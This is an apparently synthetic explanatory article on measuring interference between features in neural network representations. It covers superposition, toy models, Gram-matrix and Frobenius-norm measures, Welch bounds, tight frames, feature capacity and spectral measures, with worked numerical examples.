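# Measuring interference between features in neural network representations

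## Features, superposition and interference

A neural network such as a language model or an image classifier processes its input in layers, and each layer produces an activation vector h of m numbers. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by breaking them into understandable parts, want to know which properties of the input h represents, such as whether a text is in French or a picture contains a dog. These properties are called features. When h represents more than m features, trying to read one of them is liable to pick up traces of others, which are called interference.

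### Features as directions

Most work on the subject assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a fixed direction w_i in activation space, and the network adds that vector, scaled by the feature's current value f_i, whenever the feature is present. With d features the activation vector is a sum,

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d = Wf,

where W is the m-by-d matrix with the feature directions as its columns. If the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two neurons, a text with a French value of 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) to that layer's activations. Only this step from features to activations is linear; the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input.

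*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites, among other evidence for the hypothesis, a famous but since contested result on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions exceptions such as days and months, which some language models lay out on a circle in a plane that no single direction captures.

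There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last and admit that it is slightly circular. The definition affects measurement because interference is always relative to some list of features. Suppose that "cat" and "car" have orthogonal directions. An analyst who lists those two features finds no overlap, but an analyst who lists "cat" and a cat-and-car mixture whose direction lies halfway between them finds a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the same network.

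### Why the directions must overlap

Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so a plane has room for two. Three directions spread evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. Five directions spread evenly point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

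Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions that fit into m dimensions grows exponentially with m if a small cosine similarity between them is acceptable. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, with a little overlap between each pair, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition also relies on a result from compressed sensing. Projecting a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, but it is often possible to recover the original vector if most of its entries are zero. Features that are rarely present meet this condition, which the literature calls sparsity.

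The Gram matrix G = W^T W holds all the overlaps at once. It has a row and a column for every feature. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of w_i and w_j, and the diagonal holds the squared lengths. For the pentagon with directions of length one, the first row is

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31,

and the other rows are the same numbers shifted along. When all the directions are orthogonal, everything off the diagonal is zero, and then, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) notes, an observer can read out each feature independently of the rest.

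Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if this matrix, W^T W, is not invertible, which is always the case when d exceeds m. A network that drops a feature also meets this definition, because an all-zero column makes the matrix singular. The definition therefore makes sense only for features that the network represents. Later definitions also require that some decoder can recover the features.

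### The toy model

Whether trained networks really do this was an open matter until Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. They generate the features themselves. Each of the d values is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this vector through a bottleneck of m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then rebuild it:

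h = Wf, and f' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W f + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and b is a list of trainable offsets, one per feature. The model uses the matrix W to write the features in and its transpose to read them out. Training minimises the squared error between f and f', with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign. For comparison, they also train an otherwise identical linear version without the ReLU.

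When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the network gives each of the two most important features its own orthogonal dimension and does not store the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, whose members point in exactly opposite directions, and leaves out the fifth. At 90 percent, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The linear version never stores more than the m most important features at any sparsity, where m is the number of dimensions.

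Elhage and colleagues explain the difference as a balance between two terms in the loss. Each additional feature the network represents lowers the error, a gain they call feature benefit, while each overlap raises it. In the linear version, the error from overlap always cancels the gain. The ReLU can remove some of that error. When S is close to 1, most nonzero inputs contain a single feature. For those inputs, a negative overlap adds no error because the ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature. Training therefore favours opposed directions where possible.

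The toy model showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not how much of it occurs in a language model. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. The toy model is useful for measurement because the experimenters chose the features, so they know W exactly and can check any proposed measure against it.

### Signal and cross-talk

To read feature i from an activation vector, take the inner product of h with w_i. Substituting the sum for h gives

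w_i · h = ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j.

The term with f_i is the signal. The remaining sum is the cross-talk, or interference, and its coefficients are the off-diagonal entries in row i of the Gram matrix. The toy model adds the offset b_i to this reading and then applies the ReLU.

Suppose the formula is applied to the pentagon, with the features numbered around the circle and only feature 1 present, at value 1. The five readings before the ReLU are the first row of the Gram matrix. The ReLU removes the two negative readings, but the neighbours, features 2 and 5, still read 0.31 although neither is present. An offset of −0.31 would bring them to 0 but would also reduce feature 1's reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening its directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and an offset of −0.45, the present feature reads 1 and the absent ones read 0. This correction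 is exact only when the feature's value is 1, since a feature present at 0.5 reads 0.28. Elhage and colleagues find that their trained pentagons sit off the unit circle for this reason.

Interference gets worse when two features occur together, even though the Gram matrix is the same as in the previous example. With directions of length one and no offsets, let features 1 and 3 both be present with value 1. Each then has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, receives 0.31 from each, for a reading of 0.62. The absent feature therefore has a higher reading than either of the present ones.

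The formula assumes a tied readout, which reuses the feature directions. An untied readout has a direction v_i of its own for each feature, and Shi and colleagues write its result as

v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j + v_i · ξ,

where ξ is whatever part of the activation vector the listed features leave unexplained. The cross-talk now depends on the matrix V^T W, with the readout directions as the columns of V. Two readouts of the same layer can therefore suffer different amounts of interference even though the overlaps between the feature directions are identical.

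### Polysemantic neurons, overlapping directions and reading errors

Much of the interest in superposition began with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such a neuron, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature, but the neuron alone is poor evidence of superposition.

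Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show that neurons can be polysemantic without interference between features. In a layer of two neurons, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each carried by one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the features have the values 3 and 1, the neurons now output 1.41 and 2.83. Each output mixes both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But rotation doesn't change the Gram matrix, so the inner product of the two directions is still zero, and reading along them returns exactly 3 and 1.

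Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favors the ambiguous neuron. Inferring polysemantic neurons from interference is safer than inferring interference from polysemantic neurons, because two feature directions with a nonzero inner product must both have a nonzero entry at some neuron, and that neuron responds to both.

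Features can also overlap strongly and still be read with little error. For example, two features can share a single dimension with directions 1 and −1, so that h = f_1 − f_2. Their cosine similarity is −1, the largest possible overlap in size, but ReLU(h) returns f_1 exactly and ReLU(−h) returns f_2 exactly on every input where at most one of them is present. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, the reading fails only when both occur, which is on one input in ten thousand. For features that never occur together, the effective interference as measured in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) is zero, whatever their inner product.

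Overlap can even improve a reading. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained toy models on data recording which words occur together in passages of Wikipedia, and found that words with related meanings shared directions. When "December" was present, it contributed to the reading for "Christmas", and this contribution was usually correct because the two words tend to occur together.

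Conversely, a reading error can occur without any overlap, as in the toy model. When its five features are dense, the three that the network ignores have directions of length zero. Their inner products with every direction are zero and the Gram matrix is diagonal, but those three features can't be read at all. A measure of overlap alone would give this network a perfect score.

### Trained networks and sparse autoencoders

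The discussion so far assumed that W is known, but nobody has this matrix for a language model because nobody has a list of the model's features. Researchers have to estimate the feature directions from activations before they can compute any overlap. Classical tools such as principal component analysis return at most m directions, which is by definition fewer than the number of features if the layer is in superposition.

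The usual substitute is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations. Its encoder turns h into a longer list z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), with one entry per unit, or latent. Its decoder then reconstructs h as a sum of latent directions, each scaled by its entry in z, usually plus a constant offset. In the basic version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so each activation vector is reconstructed from a few of the many directions, which matches the form of h = Wf when features are sparse. Training uses no labels; *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that the method needs only the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8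 billion activation vectors. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents and concentrated on one with 4,096.

The experimenter chooses the number of latents, so that number alone doesn't show how many features the layer has. Each latent is an estimate of a feature, but several latents can split one feature between them, and one latent can merge several features. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder to stronger methods of sparse recovery because a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot access. Any measure computed from latents therefore depends on the choice of encoder and the number of latents.

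### Why researchers want a number

The most immediate reason to measure interference is that editing one feature changes the readings of others. To strengthen feature j, an experimenter can add c w_j to the activations, which changes the reading of every other feature i by c(w_i · w_j). In the pentagon, adding w_1 once raises two other readings by 0.31 and lowers the remaining two by 0.81. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) says that, as a direct consequence of superposition, changing one feature inevitably disturbs others that share its directions. Someone who wants a model to stop using one piece of knowledge, or who monitors a single feature as an alarm, needs to know how large the disturbance is.

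Interference also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. Multiplying the weight matrices between two interpretable components gives the direct effect of one on the other, but some of these effects exist only because components share dimensions, and such effects do nothing useful in the model. A researcher who cannot tell them from useful ones will mistake them for part of how the model works. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining the model in general.

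Measurement is also the only way to test some hypotheses about superposition. One is that overlapping features make networks vulnerable to attack, because a small change to the input can push along many overlapping directions at once. If so, training a network to resist such attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) set out to test this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They first had to devise a new measure, because the existing one, based on the norm of W, requires knowing the true features.

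"The amount of interference" can mean four things. The first is how much the feature directions overlap, which the Gram matrix shows for the pentagon. The second is how badly a readout recovers the features, which depends on the Gram matrix, the decoder and how often features occur on the same input. The third is how many features share the space. The pentagon has five features in two dimensions, or 2.5 per dimension, but calculating this requires knowing the number of features. The fourth is how much the overlap changes the network's output, which cannot be determined from W because it depends on what the later layers do with the readings.

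## Norm-based measures when the features are known

In a toy model, the experimenters know W, so they can use its entries to calculate the number of features per dimension and the overlap between features. The simplest measures are sums of the squared entries of either W or its Gram matrix.

### Counting features with the Frobenius norm

The squared Frobenius norm of W is the sum of all its squared entries. Grouping the entries by column shows that it is also the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions:

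‖W‖_F² = ‖w_1‖² + ‖w_2‖² + … + ‖w_d‖².

If every represented feature has a direction of length one and every ignored feature has length zero, the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F² is the number of represented features. Dividing it by the number of dimensions, m, gives the features per dimension, ‖W‖_F²/m. Elhage and colleagues plot the inverse, D* = m/‖W‖_F², which they call the dimensions per feature. For example, five directions of length one arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions have a squared norm of 5, so there are 2.5 features per dimension and 0.4 dimensions per feature.

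The count is right only if the lengths really are close to one or zero. Training pushes them there in the toy model, and the linear version shows why. Adapting an earlier result on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write its loss as roughly

Σ_i q_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} q_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where q_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum penalises lengths other than one, because the tied readout returns ‖w_i‖² f_i. A direction of length 0.9 returns only 0.81 of the feature's value.

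The second sum explains why some features have length zero. Suppose a single dimension already represents feature 1 with length one, and the network adds feature 2 along the same line with length a. The loss becomes q_2(1 − a²)² + (q_1 + q_2)a². If feature 1 is more important, this is lowest at a = 0, so the linear network drops feature 2 entirely rather than representing it with a small length. With a ReLU and very sparse inputs, feature 2 can point in the opposite direction with almost no interference. The loss then depends mostly on the first sum, which is lowest at a = 1.

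Elhage and colleagues describe the squared norm as "roughly" the number of learned features. For a trained pentagon it overestimates that number, because the directions are longer than one to compensate for the negative offsets. At the squared length of 1.45 calculated earlier, the ratio would be 3.6 features per dimension, although the network has five features in two dimensions, or 2.5 per dimension. The trained offsets are apparently slight, so the real error should be smaller.

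In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the offsets. When the features are dense and both are important, the loss can have a minimum where both weights are about 0.71. The two features then have the same direction, and the reading for each is half their sum. The squared norm is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as when the network stores one feature perfectly and drops the other.

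### Adding up the overlaps

The Frobenius norm of W depends only on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, whereas interference comes from the entries off the diagonal. To find out how far feature i shares its direction, Elhage and colleagues project every other direction onto it and add the squares:

Σ_{j≠i} (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length one. The sum is zero when w_i is orthogonal to all the other directions. It has no value for an ignored feature, since a vector of length zero has no unit version. In the pentagon, each of the two neighbours contributes about 0.095 and each of the other two features about 0.655, for a total of 1.5.

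Elhage and colleagues interpret a value of 1 or more as meaning that some group of other features can activate w_i as strongly as feature i can. Squaring removes the signs, so this interpretation needs care. If feature values lie between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, the two neighbours in the pentagon can raise a feature's reading by at most 0.62, while the other two can lower it by up to 1.62.

The total squared overlap, Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)², is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix. When the directions have length one, it equals the sum of the per-feature values, so the pentagon has a total of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. This sum counts each pair twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i). Counting each pair once would give 3.75.

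A network can bring the total down to zero by ignoring all but m of its features. Subtracting the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, before taking the norm removes this loophole:

‖W^T W − I‖_F² = Σ_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The first sum adds 1 for every ignored feature, and the second is the total squared overlap. For the pentagon the first sum is zero, so this measure is also 7.5. The measure equals the linear loss above with every importance set to one. According to Shi and colleagues, it is also the expected squared error of a tied linear readout when the features are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance one.

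The toy model with five features in two dimensions has three typical arrangements. The values below assume that all stored features have length one.

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Dimensions per feature | Overlap per stored feature | Total squared overlap | ‖W^T W − I‖_F² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal features, three ignored (dense inputs) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one ignored (80% sparsity) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
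| Pentagon (90% sparsity) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The last column rises with every feature the network adds. The pentagon has the largest linear readout error of the three arrangements, yet training reaches it on the sparsest inputs. This is because the ReLU removes much of the cross-talk that the norm includes. ‖W^T W − I‖_F² is therefore a poor guide to the reconstruction error of the network that produced the pentagon.

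The missing signs also matter in the second row. If the two features in each antipodal pair pointed in the same direction instead of opposite directions, every number in the row would stay the same, but no readout could tell the two features apart.

### The smallest possible overlap

A total of 7.5 is hard to judge without knowing how low it could have been. For directions of length one, the minimum follows from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. Since the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and m numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Here that means each is d/m, so

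‖W^T W‖_F² = λ_1² + … + λ_m² ≥ m(d/m)² = d²/m.

The diagonal contributes d to the left-hand side. Subtracting it gives

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

With d = 5 and m = 2 the bound is 7.5. The pentagon reaches it, so no other arrangement of five unit directions in a plane has a smaller total. The eigenvalues of the pentagon's Gram matrix are 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0 and 0.

The result is much older than the study of superposition. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, trace it to a 1974 paper by L. R. Welch, who was interested in signals for communication over several channels at once. Such signals, like feature directions, should correlate with one another as little as possible.

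The total reaches the bound exactly when the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, or equivalently when WW^T = (d/m)I. The standard name for such a set of directions is a unit-norm tight frame (*Low coherence unit norm tight frames*, 2018). The directions are spread evenly in the sense that their squared projections onto any unit vector add up to d/m. In a plane, the corners of any regular polygon form such a frame. When d = m, the only such frames are orthonormal bases, whose vectors do not overlap.

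A short proof by Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, also gives the exact excess over the minimum:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² = d(d − m)/m + ‖WW^T − (d/m)I‖_F².

For fixed d and m, the total squared overlap of unit directions depends only on how unevenly the directions are spread.

In a unit-norm tight frame, the per-feature measure also depends only on d and m. The squared projections onto w_i add up to d/m, and w_i itself contributes 1, so each feature's overlap is d/m − 1. All the pentagon's values therefore follow from its having five features in two dimensions. With 4,096 unit directions in 512 dimensions, the average overlap per feature must be at least 8 − 1 = 7. The average must exceed 1 whenever there are more than twice as many features as dimensions, so a per-feature value above 1 isn't a sign that the network has arranged them badly.

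Two arrangements with the same total can also differ greatly in quality. Three directions 120 degrees apart form a tight frame, and so do two orthogonal directions. Putting all five in one plane gives another tight frame, with a total of 7.5 and an overlap of 1.5 per feature, the same as the pentagon. But if one of the orthogonal directions coincides with one of the other three, those two features are impossible to separate.

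The largest overlap between any two directions, max_{i≠j} |w_i · w_j|, does distinguish these arrangements. It is 1 for the arrangement with the shared direction and 0.81 for the pentagon. Researchers in compressed sensing call this quantity coherence. Elhage and colleagues point out that coherence is the largest of the pairwise overlaps, while the total squared overlap is the sum of their squares.

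The minimum total also gives a minimum for the coherence. There are d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries, and the largest of their squares cannot be smaller than their average. Dividing d(d − m)/m by d(d − 1) and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

max_{i≠j} |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

The directions reach it only if they form a tight frame and every pair overlaps by the same amount, ignoring sign. Fickus and Mixon give two examples: three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, which overlap by 0.5, and the four directions from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, which overlap by 1/3. Such sets are rare, and in a real space of m dimensions they have at most m(m + 1)/2 members, or three in a plane.

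Five directions in a plane therefore cannot reach their Welch bound of √(3/8) = 0.61. The pentagon's 0.81 is the best possible, because among any five lines through a point in a plane, at least two are 36 degrees or less apart, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the Welch bound is only 0.041, but the squares of 4,095 overlaps of that size add up to the 7 per feature calculated above.

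All these bounds require vectors of length one. Datta and colleagues give a version for vectors of any length, in which d²/m becomes ‖W‖_F⁴/m. A network with shorter vectors can therefore have a smaller total even if its vectors are no better spread out.

### How the measures change with sparsity

In their first experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature having 0.7 times the importance of the one before. They plotted each feature as a bar whose length showed ‖w_i‖ and whose colour showed the per-feature overlap. In the linear model, five features had norms of about one and no overlap, and the other 15 had norms of about zero. The ReLU model gave the same result on dense inputs. With sparser inputs it stored more features, at first by placing less important ones in antipodal pairs, while the most important features kept dimensions of their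 own. On the sparsest inputs, all the features overlapped with others. The results were essentially the same for a model with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tests how abrupt these changes are by reducing the model to two features and one dimension. It varies the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 to 0.01. At each setting, it trains ten models, discards the one with the highest loss and averages the rest. The second feature is either ignored, stored alone or stored opposite the first, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Directly comparing the losses of the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) predicts similar boundaries.

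The Frobenius ratio is more useful in a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues plotted D* as the sparsity increased. The curve had plateaus at 1 and 1/2 instead of falling smoothly, which they had not expected. On the second plateau the squared norm is 60, and they found antipodal pairs in the weights, with two features in each dimension. Training produced this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The size of the model hardly mattered as long as features far outnumbered dimensions, since doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported reproducing the plot independently.

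The plateau at 1 is harder to interpret, because a squared norm of 30 doesn't have to mean that 30 of the 400 features have length one. When the features are dense and equally important, nothing favours the listed features over mixtures of them, so the network can store 30 arbitrary mixtures. The squared norm is then still 30, but it is spread over 400 directions whose squared lengths average 0.075. Elhage and colleagues consider it convenient that the norm is the same whichever mixtures the network stores. But on this plateau the ratio reflects the number of dimensions in use, rather than the number of listed features an observer could read.

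The values can change abruptly when some features are rarer than others. With five features in two dimensions, each present on 5 percent of inputs, training arranges them in a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then made one feature gradually rarer. The other four moved towards it, and when it was about 2.5 times rarer than they were, the best arrangement switched to two antipodal pairs with the rare feature ignored. If the represented features are treated as unit vectors, the total squared overlap drops from 7.5 to 4 at that point. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Values from a single training run may therefore describe an arrangement that is not the best one for that level of sparsity.

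Training can also affect which pairs of features overlap while the total stays at its minimum. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 10 dimensions and 20 features, split into two sets of ten. The features within a set always occurred together. The network learned nearly orthogonal directions within each set, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. If the directions within each set were exactly orthogonal, the total would be 20, the lower bound for 20 features in 10 dimensions. Many other arrangements have the same total, including ones where features that always occur together overlap strongly.

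### Why the measures require known features

Every measure so far is computed from the columns of W, and a language model's own weight matrices cannot be used as W. In the toy model, each column of the first weight matrix corresponds to a feature, but in a language model a column usually corresponds to a neuron or some other coordinate of the previous layer. The Frobenius norm of such a matrix therefore doesn't measure the number of features.

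Norm-based measures require knowing all the features. Suppose an analyst of the pentagon has found three neighbouring features and missed the other two. The three known directions give 1.5 features per dimension instead of 2.5, a total squared overlap of 1.69 instead of 7.5, and a squared overlap for the middle feature of 0.19 instead of 1.5. These values are correct for the three known features but badly underestimate the interference in the network, because the two missing features still contribute to every reading.

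The Frobenius ratio requires known features, and Bereska and colleagues note that it "was not intended for general superposition measurement". Elhage and colleagues introduced it to study features of equal importance. Bereska and colleagues also object that multiplying the weights by a constant changes the result. They still use ‖W‖_F²/m as a baseline for their own measure on toy models because they found no other weight-based measure to compare it with.

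## Why norms depend on scale, and measures that do not

Doubling the length of each of the pentagon's five unit directions leaves the angles between them unchanged but increases the norm-based measures. The squared Frobenius norm rises from 5 to 20, so the estimated number of features per dimension rises from 2.5 to 10. Each entry of the Gram matrix grows by a factor of 4 and its square by a factor of 16, so the total squared overlap rises from 7.5 to 120. From the ratio of 10 alone, an analyst would conclude that the plane holds 20 features instead of five.

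### Why the toy model hides the problem

The toy model's tied readout keeps the lengths close to one, since doubling W would quadruple every reading.

Many networks read features out with separate weights. If the readout directions are the columns of V, the readings are V^T W f, and for any positive number c

(V/c)^T (cW) f = V^T W f.

Multiplying W by 2 and dividing V by 2 leaves every output unchanged but quadruples the Frobenius ratio. This is also true with a ReLU between the two matrices, as long as the layer's offsets are doubled too, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for c > 0.

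Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of all squared weights, selects one value of c, because the penalty c²‖W‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²/c² is lowest when its two terms are equal. That value is not useful, because the norm of W then depends on the size of the readout as well as on the number of features.

Rescaling every direction to length one turns the overlaps into cosine similarities, which do not depend on length. It also removes the differences in length that distinguish the features a network represents from those it ignores. If training leaves an ignored feature with a direction of length 0.001, rescaling makes it count as much as any other.

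### Feature capacity

Feature capacity keeps the relative lengths of the directions and drops only their common scale:

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

The sum includes j = i, so the denominator is the numerator plus the squared overlaps with all other features. C_i equals 1 when w_i is orthogonal to every other direction and falls as the overlaps grow. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) interprets C_i as the fraction of a dimension that the network allocates to feature i, and sets it to 0 for an ignored feature, where the formula gives 0/0.

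Elhage and colleagues had already used a "feature dimensionality" that looks different:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)².

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length one. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of D_i by ‖w_i‖² gives C_i, so the two are equal, as Shi and colleagues point out.

When the directions have length one, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its squared overlaps with the other features. This formula gives the values for the standard shapes.

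| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlap with the other features | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | one of −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | two of −1/2 | 1/(1 + 2/4) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | three of −1/3 | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | squares add up to 1.5 | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 |

Each value is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, because all four shapes are unit-norm tight frames, which divide their space equally among the features.

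If the features are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance one, the capacity C_i is also the share of the variance in feature i's tied reading that comes from feature i itself. The reading has variance Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², and feature i contributes ‖w_i‖⁴ of it. Scherlis and colleagues derive C_i as the squared correlation between a feature and its reading. Doubling W multiplies both the signal and the cross-talk by 4, so the correlation stays the same.

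The capacities of all features add up to at most the rank of W, which is at most m. All three arrangements in the toy model reach this limit of 2. The pentagon gives 5 × 2/5, two orthogonal features give 1 + 1, and two antipodal pairs give 4 × 1/2. The total therefore does not show how many features there are. It is also not a strong test of how well training has arranged them, because random directions can come close to the maximum. Two random unit directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions have a total capacity of about 455, or 89 percent of the maximum.

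Capacity is computed from squared overlaps and shares some of their limitations. It doesn't distinguish two features with the same direction from an antipodal pair, since each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both cases. A capacity of 1 also doesn't guarantee a strong signal, since a direction of length 0.001 has a capacity of 1 if it is orthogonal to all the others.

Rescaling a single direction changes the capacities. If w_1 and w_2 are unit directions 60 degrees apart, their inner product is 0.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If w_2 doubles in length, the first feature's capacity drops to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the second's rises to 16/(16 + 1) = 0.94. The cosine similarity between the two directions is still 0.5.

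Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of feature directions, and whether that is a flaw depends on what the lengths mean. If both features take values between 0 and 1, the feature with the longer direction disturbs the other more, and cosine similarity does not measure this difference. But the unit of a feature is often arbitrary. Recording how French a text is on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 makes the direction 100 times shorter without changing the network. Scaling every feature to have a variance of one removes this ambiguity, and the statistical interpretation of capacity already requires it.

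Scherlis and colleagues trained a model to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values with fewer neurons than features. In this model, capacity accounts for all the loss that interference causes. The overlaps affect the expected loss only through the term 2‖w_i‖⁴(1/C_i − 1) for each feature, so the researchers could solve for the best allocation of capacity directly. Features get fractional capacities only if their distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and sparsity tends to produce such tails.

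As an example, their formulas can be applied to six features and three neurons, where each feature is present on 18 percent of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, and five of the features are equally important. The sixth gets no capacity if it is less than 0.32 times as important as the others, half a dimension if it is equally important, and a whole dimension from about 1.9 times. The allocation is less smooth in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where Scherlis and colleagues found a large region in which capacities stay near 1/2, presumably because of antipodal pairs.

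### The frame operator and spectral measures

The Gram matrix contains the overlap between each pair of features, and reordering the features permutes its rows and columns. *Spectral Superposition* instead uses the frame operator, F = WW^T, which has a row and a column for each dimension rather than each feature. F is the sum of w_j w_j^T over all features, so it does not depend on their order. F and the Gram matrix have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

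The paper illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the third axis. The frame operator stretches every vector in the plane by a factor of 1.5 and every vector along the axis by a factor of 2. The plane and the axis are therefore its eigenspaces, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 2.

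The spectral measure of a feature records what fraction of its squared length lies in each eigenspace. For "rock" everything lies at eigenvalue 1.5, and for "heads" everything lies at 2. Capacity follows directly from these fractions:

C_i = ‖w_i‖² / λ̄_i,

where λ̄_i is the average eigenvalue, weighted by the feature's fractions. This gives 1/1.5 = 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads", as before.

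Two features can overlap only through an eigenspace in which both have a component. The eigenspaces therefore show which groups of features can interfere with one another, even when the order of the columns makes the blocks in the Gram matrix hard to see. Doubling W multiplies every eigenvalue by 4 but does not change the fractions or the capacities.

The same fractions give a short proof of the bound on total capacity. The average of 1/λ is at least 1 divided by the average of λ, so C_i is at most ‖w_i‖² times the feature's average of 1/λ. Within an eigenspace of eigenvalue λ, the squared lengths of all the features' components add up to λ times the eigenspace's dimension. Dividing by λ leaves the dimension, and the dimensions of the eigenspaces with nonzero eigenvalues add up to the rank of W.

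Total capacity reaches the rank only if every feature lies in a single eigenspace, in which case the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues proved an equivalent result in 2022. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) do not meet this condition. Their frame operator has eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38, and the first direction has 72 percent of its squared length in one eigenspace and 28 percent in the other. The average of the eigenvalues, weighted by these shares, is 2, so the first direction has a capacity of 0.5. The second has a capacity of 0.8, so the total is 1.3, below the rank of 2.

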